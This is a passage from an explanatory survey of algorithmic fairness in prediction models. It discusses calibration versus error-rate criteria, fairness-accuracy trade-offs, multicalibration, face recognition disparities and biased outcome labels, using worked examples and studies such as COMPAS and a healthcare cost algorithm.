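Hedden allows that violating one of the ten criteria may still be evidence of unfairness, and that satisfying calibration is probably not enough for fairness. Assessing fairness may also require inspecting the system to see whether it uses group membership or a proxy for it, or sets different thresholds for different groups. Even a fair prediction can contribute to an unjust decision. The handbook chapter *Fairness* goes further on this point. It accepts calibration as a good measure of fairness but argues that, where the background institutions are unjust, other values of justice should take priority over it.

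### What unequal errors are evidence of

Hellman thinks that calibration and predictive value are the wrong measures for detecting unfairness, because they concern belief. An officer can use them to judge how likely a flagged person is to reoffend. Fairness usually concerns what people do, and the right action also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. An airport searches travellers on slight suspicion, because missing a bomb is far worse than searching someone needlessly. A criminal court requires near certainty, and the English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

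From this Hellman derives a measure called error ratio parity, which compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. A jury that convicted white defendants only if their guilt was beyond reasonable doubt, but Black defendants if guilt was more likely than not, would plainly be discriminating by race. Hellman argues that one can also describe this discrimination as striking a different balance between wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals for each race. For COMPAS, the ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white ones, which looks like this kind of double standard.

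But a single standard can also produce unequal ratios of error rates. The parole office's original model has a ratio of 6 in group A (24% to 4%) and 0.25 in group B (5% to 20%), yet it applies one threshold to calibrated scores in both. Hellman concedes this. A policy on how to balance mistakes applies to people about whom the evidence is equally strong, while error rates combine people about whom it is strong, weak and middling. Unequal ratios are therefore not unfair in themselves, but Hellman considers them a reason to suspect unfairness, at least when the group with the worse ratio has suffered discrimination before. The records may be inaccurate in a way that counts against that group, or accurate but reflect an earlier injustice that the model carries forward.

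An auditor could reach this suspicion without computing the ratio, because both of Hellman's worries are about the base rates, which can be read from the records. Hellman answers that the ratio shows how the base rates affect people once a model acts on them, and so gives a moral reason to spend money on checking the data. That seems fair, but it means the ratio measures what is at stake rather than testing for bias.

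Seth Lazar and Jake Stone make a different objection to Hedden. Their paper *On the Site of Predictive Justice* argues that when a model performs worse for a systematically disadvantaged group, the predictions themselves can be open to criticism for that reason, however they are later used. Lazar's handout for a 2023 talk on the paper places this view between two others. Minimalists think engineers should focus on a model's performance and leave social costs to policymakers, while maximalists think engineers should set aside abstract criteria and work towards a just society. Lazar and Stone hold that a distinct standard of justice applies to predictive models, and that engineers are responsible for meeting it.

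The coin case is not a counterexample to this theory, because room B is not a disadvantaged group. But the theory needs a measure of performance, and the result for COMPAS depends on which measure is used. ProPublica also tested how often the score correctly ranked two defendants by risk, which was 62.5% of the time for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants. The score did slightly worse for Black defendants when measured by the share of correct flags and non-flags, and much better for them when measured by false negatives. Hellman adds that the direction of the errors also matters. An exam might be less accurate for men only because it gives good grades to some unprepared men, in which case men as a group would have little reason to complain.

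A third possibility is that none of these measures identifies the underlying problem. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that both track crime patterns and harm some groups more than others. It argues that no current theory, including predictive justice, can fully explain why one seems morally worse.

### Does fairness require calibration?

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, uses the example of an ordinary hiring committee to argue that a fair procedure can violate calibration. The other writers discussed so far all accept that calibration is at least a good thing.

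A position has 500 male and 500 female applicants. Because past discrimination kept women from getting the necessary experience, only 20 of the women are qualified, compared with 180 of the men. The committee ignores gender and correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and judged so | 162 | 18 |
| Qualified, but judged unqualified | 18 | 2 |
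| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| Unqualified, and judged so | 288 | 432 |

The committee's false positive and false negative rates are each 10% for both sexes. But of the men it judges qualified, 84% are qualified, compared with only 27% of the women, so its verdicts are badly miscalibrated. Researchers often test employers for bias by sending them identical applications under male and female names. This committee would pass such a test, and most people would say it deserves to pass.

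Lippert-Rasmussen presents this as three claims that cannot all be true: that miscalibration isn't unfair bias in hiring, that it is unfair bias in sentencing, and that hiring and sentencing don't differ in this respect. Lippert-Rasmussen considers possible differences, such as the use of a computer, the harm of punishment or the role of the state, but finds none convincing and so rejects the second claim. On this view, miscalibration is not a sign of unfairness if it merely reflects different base rates.

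Suppose the committee starts adding five points to every man's result. A man judged qualified may still be more likely to be qualified than a woman judged qualified, so the verdicts may still be miscalibrated. If miscalibration were unfair, men could still rightly complain of bias against them while receiving a bonus for being men, which is hard to believe.

A defender of Hedden could only partly answer this example by pointing out that the committee gives yes-or-no verdicts and that the table violates equal positive predictive value, a criterion Hedden also rejects. If the committee turned its verdicts into probabilities while still ignoring gender, it would have to give everyone it judged qualified the same score. The correct score for men and women together is 69%, which is too low for the men and far too high for the women. To calibrate the scores within groups, the committee would have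 to look at gender and mark women down for it.

Hedden considers a similar case in which the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in one room has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in the other has a 30% chance. The only calibrated method is to score people by their room. If fairness cannot require both calibration and blindness to groups, Hedden is inclined to drop the blindness requirement. The case of Lippert-Rasmussen's committee makes that choice much harder to accept. Hedden and Lippert-Rasmussen disagree about whether a person's group may count as evidence about that person, and we cannot settle that question with error rates.

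Benjamin Eva objects instead that the usual test of calibration is too weak. COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10, not probabilities, so nobody can check whether 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend. Northpointe's defenders checked for weak calibration, which means that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Eva argued in 2022 that weak calibration is not sufficient for fairness and that base rate tracking is at least necessary. Base rate tracking requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates.

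The parole office's scores average 50% in group A and 20% in group B, which matches the base rates exactly. Suppose somebody changes every score of 80% to 95%. People with the same score still have the same rearrest rate in both groups, so the new scores are weakly calibrated. But they average 59% and 23%, which widens the gap from 30 points to 36. A test for weak calibration would not detect that the new scores exaggerate the difference between the groups.

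In ProPublica's table, COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white ones, a gap of 24 points, although the gap in new arrests was only 12. A gap in flags can be larger than the gap in base rates even when the scores behind the flags track those rates perfectly. The parole office's original model has such scores, yet it flags 60% of A and 20% of B, a gap of 40 points. ProPublica's flag rates therefore can't show that COMPAS's scores fail to track base rates. Testing that would first require deciding how much risk each of its ten ranks stands for.

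Eva's criterion, base rate tracking, is strictly weaker than full calibration but still conflicts with equalised odds outside trivial cases, as Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*. Under equalised odds, people without the outcome have the same average score, x, in both groups, and people with it have the same average score, y. A group with base rate p then has an average score of x + p(y − x), so the gap between the groups' average scores is the gap in their base rates multiplied by (y − x). Base rate tracking requires these two gaps to match, so y − x has to be 1, which again means perfect prediction.

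### Calibrated scores that discriminate

Full calibration also has a weakness, because a model can achieve it while ignoring useful information. Suppose the parole office flags everyone who scores above 40%. With the original model, this flags the same people as before. Then the office stops using the features that distinguish people within group A, but keeps using them for group B. Everyone in A now scores 50%. The scores are still calibrated within groups, since half of A has a rearrest on file, but the office flags all 1,000 people in A, including 400 whose full files indicate a 5% risk.

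If someone at the office did this on purpose, it would be discrimination, and calibration would not reveal it. Redlining, in which American lenders refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, could work similarly. A lender that looks only at an applicant's postcode may be right about the average resident and still turn away many people who would repay. This is one reason the statistician Sharad Goel, in an abstract published under *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel’s two talks at Columbia next week)*, says that calibration "provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable". Goel would rather treat people of similar risk similarly, using the most accurate risk estimates available.

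Error rates, which Hedden argued need not be equal for a model to be fair, do reveal the bias in this case. Group A's false positive rate rises from 24% to 100%, while group B's stays at 5%. But the groups' error rates would also differ, though by less, in an office that had done nothing wrong. To distinguish the two cases, an auditor has to check the individual files for a feature the model ignored that would separate low-risk people from high-risk people with the same score. In the altered model for group A, such a feature would separate them immediately.

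Sometimes the ignored feature is group membership itself. ProPublica found that 61% of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 48% of the women. The score was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex, so a judge who took it at face value would have overestimated the risk that high-scoring women would reoffend. Northpointe sold a separate version of the test for women, but Broward County did not use it. Hellman gives a possible example for race, in which unstable housing might predict reoffending among white people but not among Black people. A model that is not allowed to consider race would then give housing the wrong weight for both groups.

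## Does making a model fairer make it less accurate?

In Hellman's housing example, a rule meant to make a model fairer makes it less accurate. Many researchers consider this normal and call the trade-off "inherent". Others have adjusted models for jails, schools and housing inspectors to make them fairer and found almost no loss of accuracy.

### The argument from constraints

Suppose the parole office could list every rule its software might produce, along with each rule's accuracy on the files. Without a fairness constraint, it would choose the most accurate rule. If it added a constraint, it would cross out every rule that fails the criterion and choose the most accurate of the rest. That rule was also on the original list, so it can't be more accurate than the office's first choice, though it can be equally accurate if the most accurate rule meets the criterion.

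The argument holds only when the files, the list of rules and the measure of accuracy stay the same. A constraint can even improve accuracy on new cases, because it can stop a model from fitting chance patterns in the sample, as the penalty in ridge regression does. Plečko and Bareinboim note in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* that correcting a model's calibration sometimes has this effect.

How much accuracy a model loses depends on the fairness criterion. Suppose a model predicts every record in the two-group example correctly, flagging 500 of the 1,000 people in group A and 200 of the 1,000 in group B. Statistical parity requires the office to flag the same number in each group. If it flags 350, it misses 150 people in A who have a rearrest on file and wrongly flags 150 in B who do not, for 300 errors in total. The total is the same at any common rate from 20% to 50%, because flagging one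 more person in each group removes an error in A and adds one in B. Outside that range the total is higher, so accuracy under statistical parity is at most 85%. Equalised odds requires no loss of accuracy here, because the model makes no errors in either group and so already satisfies it.

The office's original model, with its scores of 80% and 5%, loses accuracy if it has to meet either statistical parity or equalised odds. Withdrawing 400 of A's 600 flags achieves statistical parity with the smallest loss of accuracy. To achieve equalised odds with the smallest loss, using only the two scores, the office withdraws about 13% of A's flags at random and flags a random one in six of the unflagged people in B. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 21% and a false negative rate of 17%.

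| Model | Accuracy without a constraint | With statistical parity | With equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office's original model | 89% | 77% | 81% |
| A perfect model | 100% | 85% | 100% |

Requiring statistical parity lowers the original model's accuracy by 12 points and the perfect model's by 15. Requiring equalised odds lowers the original model's accuracy but doesn't affect the perfect model's.

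### An estimate from Florida

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known estimate of how much is lost by making a model fairer, using the Broward County records from the COMPAS dispute. It treats the decision to detain a defendant before trial as an optimisation problem. Let p be the chance that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and c the number of violent crimes a detention must prevent, on average, to be worthwhile. Detaining that defendant has an expected net benefit of p − c, so the best rule detains everyone whose p is above c, whatever their race. The paper proves that the best rule under statistical parity, or under equal false positive rates, also uses thresholds, but generally a different one for each group.

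They then trained their own risk model, without race as a feature, on 3,377 defendants. They compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants, and estimated how much more violent crime released defendants would commit under the other rules than under a single threshold.

| Constraint | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
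| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Statistical parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold, however, detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among those who committed no violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white ones.

These figures come from one county, use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, and cover only immediate effects. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also mention options their calculation leaves out, such as giving released defendants social services to reduce reoffending. But their estimate shows that the loss could be large enough to matter to a court.

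### The frontier between fairness and accuracy

A developer can also settle for partial equality. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of models that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies it for a single linear model used for two groups, red and blue, in which the same features predict the outcome differently. Lenders in the United States face this situation because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is commonly read as forbidding separate models for different groups. The coefficients that predict best for red borrowers will predict less well for blue borrowers.

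Fallah and colleagues define unfairness as the difference between the two groups' average squared errors. In the cases they focus on, a planner picks a point on the frontier by weighting the red group's error by λ and the blue group's by 1 − λ. If 90% of the population is red, setting λ to 0.9 minimises the average error per person, while setting it to 0.5 gives the two groups equal weight.

Earlier theory assumed that the planner knew the whole population, but a real planner has only a sample from which to estimate the model she wants. Fallah and colleagues show that the resulting loss is uneven across groups, and can raise one group's error while lowering the other's. A planner who means to weight the groups equally may therefore get a model that in effect favours one of them. They recommend planning the data collection to counter this. If the planner already knows how the features are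 distributed in each group, she should collect more outcomes from the group that matters more to her objective and is harder to estimate. If she doesn't know this, and the groups differ greatly, she should collect similar amounts of data from each.

Than (2026) derives more general limits in *No-Free-Fairness*. One is that if even the best possible rule makes errors on some share of a group, any rule with equal error rates across groups must make errors on at least that share of everyone. The parole model is wrong about 14% of group A and 8% of group B. If nobody can improve the predictions for A, the office can equalise the error rates only by making 60 more mistakes in B, which helps nobody in A. The same limit applies if better rules exist but the chosen type of model is too simple to express them.

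Than also argues that learning from limited data makes unequal errors unavoidable, even when a perfectly accurate rule exists. The theorem behind this claim shows only that, in the worst case, the expected ratio of one group's error to the other's is at least a quarter. This does not rule out equal errors, which would give a ratio of 1. Small groups are often harder to learn about, as Than says, but how much harder depends on the data.

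### Where a group's errors come from

Making more mistakes in group B is a poor remedy if the office could make fewer in A. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, propose finding out why a group's error rate is high before imposing any constraint. They split the gap between two groups into the three parts of expected error:

error gap = (noise in A − noise in B) + (bias in A − bias in B) + (variance in A − variance in B)

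The error in yes-or-no predictions can be split into bias, variance and noise. These are defined using a main prediction for each person, which is the majority vote of many models of the same type, each trained on a different sample. Bias is how often the main prediction differs from the prediction of the best possible rule using the same features. Variance is how often a single trained model differs from the main prediction. Noise is how often even the best possible rule is wrong. The full formula adjusts some signs and weights, because a model that differs from a wrong main prediction improves on it.

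Each part has its own remedy. A gap in variance often means one group has too few records, so the developer should collect more. A gap in bias means the type of model fits one group better than the other, and a more flexible one may help. A gap in noise means the features are less informative about one group, so the developer needs new ones. Chen and colleagues prove that without new features, the only way to close a gap in noise is to add bias or variance to the best possible rule. In that case, making the model fairer does make it less accurate.

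In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used American census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The model missed 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men. When the training set grew from 1,000 records to 10,000, the gap in false negative rates shrank by 40%, but they estimated that even unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 points. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women but 16% of the high-earning men, which suggests that the features explained men's salaries better. More detailed job categories might have helped.

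Chen and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Their model's error rates for Black and Hispanic patients were very different. Unequal base rates cannot explain that gap, because the two groups died at similar rates, 10.9% and 10.3%. The researchers consider it unethical to equalise errors in such a setting by randomising predictions, as the parole office's lottery does.

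The split is hard to apply in practice. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that noise and bias both depend on a comparison with the best possible classifier, which developers usually do not have. They can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data, but to tell noise from bias, they may have to try the remedies and see which one works.

### Face recognition

In the simplest face recognition task, software compares two photos and judges whether they show the same person. Each judgment is either right or wrong, and software that was always right would have an error rate of zero for every group. Reducing the errors for a group with a higher error rate makes the system both fairer and more accurate.

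Variance, bias and noise could all contribute to face recognition being less accurate for some groups. If a developer has few training photos of older Black women, the model's results for them will depend heavily on which photos those are (variance). A model whose design suits some faces better than others may need a different design, even if it has many training photos (bias). If a camera underexposes dark skin, the image lacks detail, and the remedy is a better photo (noise). Chen and colleagues did not test face recognition, so their results don't show how much each one contributes there.

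In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that most face recognition algorithms matched photos of some demographic groups better than others. The size of the difference depended on the algorithm, its use and the photos. Algorithms have improved since then. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that new algorithms had taken the lead in NIST's tests but the demographic gaps persisted. The gaps may persist partly because of how people measure them. If false matches fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 for one group, and from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 for another, both groups' error rates fall by 90%, but the first group's rate is still ten times the second's.

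The remaining errors can lead to wrongful arrests. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), inspectors found in November 2026 that the algorithm British police use to search for suspects after an event was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found officers uploading blurred photos and treating a match as evidence when it was only a lead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. In one, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A better algorithm would reduce such cases, and so would officers checking matches against other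 evidence, such as video.

### Multicalibration

A single procedure can sometimes improve both accuracy and a form of fairness. As shown earlier, the parole office can satisfy calibration within groups by giving everyone in group A a score of 50%. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum proposed in 2017, prevents this by requiring calibration in many overlapping groups at once, such as people in A, people under 25 and people with no earlier conviction.

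A developer starts with any set of scores and a list of groups, and then does the following.

1. For each group and each score, find the people who have both, and compare their score with the share of them who have the outcome.
2. If the two differ by more than a chosen tolerance, move those people's scores by the difference.
3. Check every combination again, since one correction can upset another, and stop when all of them are within the tolerance.

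Suppose the 400 low-risk people in A are exactly the ones with no earlier conviction. The developer finds that only 5% (20 out of 400) of the people with no earlier conviction and a score of 50% are rearrested, and lowers their scores to 5%. Of the 600 people in A who still have a score of 50%, 480 are rearrested, so the developer raises their scores to 80%. The two corrections restore the office's original model.

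The corrections also reduce the average squared loss from 0.16 to 0.0925. Suppose that outcomes in some combination exceed the scores by δ on average. Raising a person's score s by δ reduces that person's loss by (y − s)² − (y − s − δ)², which equals 2δ(y − s) − δ², where y is the outcome. Since y − s averages δ, the average reduction is δ². If the combination contains a share w of the population, the overall loss falls by wδ². The two reductions are 0.2 × 0.45² and 0.3 × 0.30², which add up to 0.0675. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually end as long as the developer ignores very small combinations.

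Multicalibration's guarantee applies to the records the developer used. A combination with only eight people gives an unreliable percentage, and correcting scores to match it can make predictions for new people worse. A long list of groups therefore needs a lot of data. Multicalibration also cannot correct a difference that no group on the list captures, and it leaves error rates unequal when base rates differ, as the impossibility theorems imply.

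### Models of nearly equal accuracy

The parole model makes 220 errors in 2,000 predictions, 140 in group A and 80 in group B. A model with 110 errors in each group would be just as accurate, at 89%. Than connects such cases with underspecification, in which several solutions fit the data equally well but perform very differently on subgroups.

One reason such alternatives exist is that features contain overlapping information. A model might predict rearrest mainly from the number of earlier arrests or mainly from the age at first arrest. The choice could shift errors from one group to the other while barely changing the total number of errors.

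Another reason is that decisions near the threshold have little effect on accuracy. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and the threshold is 50%. In A, 100 people have a score of 51%, and in B, 100 people have a score of 49%. The most accurate rule flags the hundred in A and not the hundred in B. Reversing both decisions adds two expected errors in each hundred, so accuracy falls by 0.2 points, but the gap between the groups' flag rates narrows by 20 points. Further changes reduce accuracy more, because they involve people whose scores are further from the threshold. The parole model has nobody near 50%, so statistical parity greatly lowers its accuracy.

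The office would then flag people in B who are slightly less risky than people it leaves alone in A. Goel, who wants to treat people of similar risk similarly, would presumably object to setting the two groups' thresholds far apart. A developer could avoid separate thresholds by training many models and choosing the fairest of those that are nearly as accurate as the best, but even that model may not be fair enough.

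### Evidence from working programmes

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) looked for the trade-off in four programmes that could help only some of the people in need.

| Setting | Whom or what the model selects | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of being jailed again | Race and ethnicity |
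| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Properties likely to have serious violations | Higher- and lower-income areas |
| School dropout, El Salvador | 10,000 students | Students over the usual age and others |
| Crowdfunding for American classrooms | 1,000 projects at risk of missing their target | Poorer schools and others |

Rodolfa and colleagues built the first three models with government agencies and the fourth from public data. They measured accuracy by the share of selected cases that had the predicted outcome. They measured fairness by recall, the share of cases with the outcome that were selected, which is 100% minus the false negative rate. They chose a separate cut-off for each group to equalise recall while keeping the total number selected fixed. They set the cut-offs on past data and tested them on a later period, as an agency would have to.

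Before the adjustment, every setting had a large gap between groups. In the Kansas data, the chosen models reached white people in need at a rate 40% to 100% higher than Black people in need. Afterwards, the two rates were nearly equal. The share of correct selections changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings. Choosing among models would not have been enough in the main Kansas test, because every unadjusted model had a significant gap. The adjustment was less consistent for Hispanic people, who made up only about 11% of those data.

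These results are not directly comparable with those from Florida. Rodolfa and colleagues equalised recall in programmes that offer help, and counted correct selections. Corbett-Davies and colleagues applied other fairness criteria to detention decisions, and counted crimes committed by the people released.

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) studied property tax on a much larger scale. American counties tax homes in proportion to an assessor's estimate of their value. If the assessor values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000, a 1% tax takes 1.2% of the cheaper home's value and 0.9% of the more expensive one's. The paper used 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023, took the sale price as each home's true value, and found this pattern in 98% of counties. The main cause is poor information. An assessor who knows little about a house will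 estimate a value close to the local average, which is too high for cheap houses and too low for expensive ones.

They first compared a model that used three features of each property with one that used every available feature. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. They then added public census data about each neighbourhood to the assessments that counties actually use. Both measures changed significantly in only 238 of 1,619 counties. Both improved in 229 of these, and there was a trade-off in the other 9.

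However, more accurate assessments are not always fairer. Owners of expensive homes appeal more often; in Cook County, Illinois, owners in the top fifth by sale price appealed at four times the rate of those in the bottom fifth. A successful appeal usually corrects an assessment that was too high, which makes assessments more accurate overall. But if mainly owners of expensive homes get their errors corrected, the tax becomes less fair.

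### Is the trade-off only a way of framing the problem?

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, argue that researchers choose to frame fairness and accuracy as opposed, then treat the conflict as a finding. Plotting the two as a trade-off curve assumes that more of one means less of the other, as when a factory with limited steel must choose between making cars and planes. Researchers also talk about the "cost of fairness" but seldom the "cost of accuracy", so only advocates of fairness have to justify their position. Cooper and Abrams add that equal rates across groups are not always fair, and that when labels are wrong, a measured loss of accuracy can be an error in the measurement.

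They also object to the usual remedy of collecting more data about a disadvantaged group, because it can mean more surveillance of people whom the authorities already watch closely, while the better-off group gives up nothing. This objection to Chen and colleagues' approach is serious in policing but weaker in property tax, where the census data are already public.

*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the complaint about framing. The researchers surveyed 777 people in the United States, asking them to choose between options for automated decisions. In the hiring version, the options ranged from a system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that favoured nobody but was highly incorrect. No option did well on both fairness and accuracy, but in their comments participants described unfair outcomes as failures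 of accuracy.

Poe and El Mestari (2023) reply in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* that the way a problem is framed cannot create the differences that exist between groups in the population. They are right about statistical parity, since the 300 errors in the two-group example follow from base rates of 50% and 20%, whatever language researchers use. Cooper and Abrams also go too far when they say that optimisation necessarily puts fairness and accuracy in conflict. A fairness constraint can leave accuracy unchanged, as equalised odds does when the model is perfect.

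But Poe and El Mestari also claim too much. They hold that all the fairness measures in machine learning amount to requiring similar outcomes for groups, and conclude that fairness and accuracy always conflict where groups differ. Equalised odds is a counterexample, because a perfectly accurate model satisfies it even where groups differ. Cooper and Abrams are also right that a frontier describes only the best available models. The county assessors were far from the frontier, and could improve both fairness and accuracy.

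### What decides the cost

Plečko and Bareinboim attribute much of the disagreement to the choice of fairness criterion. They observe that studies finding no trade-off often use equalised odds or calibration, both of which allow the best possible predictions. They test a stricter constraint, which removes the influence of race or sex on a prediction, including indirect influence through factors such as education. If the true outcomes depend on race or sex in those ways, a perfect model violates the constraint. On several real datasets, they almost always found a trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

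When a perfect model would meet the fairness criterion, how much accuracy is lost by enforcing it depends on why the current model makes errors. If the cause is missing records or an unsuitable type of model, developers can fix it, and predictions may improve for both groups. If the features reveal less about one group and nobody can measure better ones, equal error rates require worse predictions for the other group.

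The number of people a programme can select may matter too. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that their adjustments reduced accuracy only slightly partly because each programme selected a small number of high-scoring cases. Many people just above and just below a high cut-off have the predicted outcome, so replacing a few selected people from one group with people from another loses little accuracy. They expect a larger programme, with a lower cut-off, to need bigger adjustments and lose more accuracy.

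Their method also requires a separate cut-off for each group, so a lender that has to apply a single model and cut-off to everyone cannot use it. That lender has to look for a fairer model among those of similar accuracy, or pay for better data.

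## What if the records used to measure accuracy are themselves biased?

Most estimates of how much accuracy a model loses when it is made fairer come from comparing its predictions with recorded outcomes. If the records are wrong more often about one group than another, a model that agrees with them perfectly will repeat their errors. An adjustment that seems to make the model less accurate may then bring its predictions closer to the true outcomes. Researchers use the term "label bias" for systematic differences between recorded and true outcomes.

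### How records come to differ from the facts

A recorded outcome is often a proxy for something harder to measure. A parole office wants to know who will commit another crime, but its files only list arrests. An arrest depends partly on whether the police found out what a person did, so the same conduct can leave different records. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black people for drug offences. They say the limited evidence on violent crime suggests that uneven policing is not a major factor. Arrest records can therefore be badly biased for some offences but fairly reliable for others.

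Other labels record somebody's judgement. A model trained on past hiring decisions learns whom managers chose, and those may not be the applicants who would have done the job well. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) cites evidence that employers are much less likely to interview applicants with African American names, and that doctors miss heart disease more often in women than in men. A model trained on those diagnoses would learn to classify some women with heart disease as healthy.

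Records can also be missing outcomes. Suppose a bank lends to 600 of 1,000 applicants and 540 of them repay. If none of the other 400 would have repaid, the repayment rate for all applicants would be 54%. If all of them would have, it would be 94%. The bank can't narrow that range from its own records. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden, such as an illness in a patient nobody tested, from outcomes that never happen, such as repayment of a loan the bank never made. A developer can fill the gaps with a second model's predictions, but according to the paper, errors in those predictions can amplify biases. Missing outcomes also make it harder to determine the fairness-accuracy frontier, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies how much researchers can still learn about it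 from the outcomes they observe.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known case of a misleading proxy comes from American healthcare, where health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores that one widely used algorithm gave patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015 (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019). The main sample had 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

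The algorithm did not use race. It used a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict how much their care would cost the following year. As predictions of cost, its scores were close to calibrated by race. At the median score, the following year's care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

The researchers then compared the scores with patients' health. At the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia in Black patients than in white patients with the same score. The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost had to understate Black patients' need. Obermeyer and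 colleagues suggest that spending was lower because poverty makes care harder to reach even for people with insurance, and that distrust and discrimination may also play a part.

To estimate the effect, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the patients the hospital identified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used each patient's actual illnesses, which can't be known in advance. For a more realistic comparison, they trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label, and looked at the top 3% of scores from each.

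| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on illness was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, and it nearly doubled the Black share of the group. None of the three models had a fairness constraint. Whether changing the label made the algorithm more accurate depends on what it was meant to predict, and its stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs.

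Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined cost and health, which cut the excess to 7,758.

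A count of chronic illnesses is also a proxy, since a doctor has to diagnose an illness before it is counted. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the count understates their need, and the true gap is larger than the study found. The blood tests help because they depend less on a doctor's opinion, although someone still has to order them.

Adding more variables to a model does not fix a biased label, and may make its effects worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) compares two models trained to predict rearrest, one using age and past arrests and the other also using neighbourhood. When the researchers tested both against simulated data on actual offending, the model without neighbourhood did better under some assumptions about how the data arose. Neighbourhood can help predict arrests because police patrol some areas more than others, so a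 model that uses it can get better at predicting arrests without getting better at predicting offending.

### One set of records, three stories

In the two-group example, the records show a rearrest for 500 of the 1,000 people in group A and 200 of the 1,000 in group B. Suppose that half of each group actually reoffended, but the police never arrested 300 of B's 500 reoffenders. A model that matches the records perfectly flags 500 people in A and 200 in B. Its accuracy measured against the records is 100%, but it misses 300 reoffenders in B, so its actual accuracy across all 2,000 people is only 85%.

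A model that is right about everyone flags 500 people in each group and satisfies statistical parity. But 300 of its correct flags don't match the records, so its measured accuracy is 85%. An auditor who had only the records would report that parity had lowered accuracy by 15 points, and would recommend the worse model.

The same files are consistent with other explanations. Perhaps only 200 people in each group reoffended, and the police arrested 300 people in group A who had done nothing, or the files may be correct. The table gives the accuracy of three models under each explanation, assuming each model flags as many of the true reoffenders as it can.

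| Model | On the files | If B is under-recorded | If A is over-recorded | If the files are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 500 in A and 200 in B | 100% | 85% | 85% | 100% |
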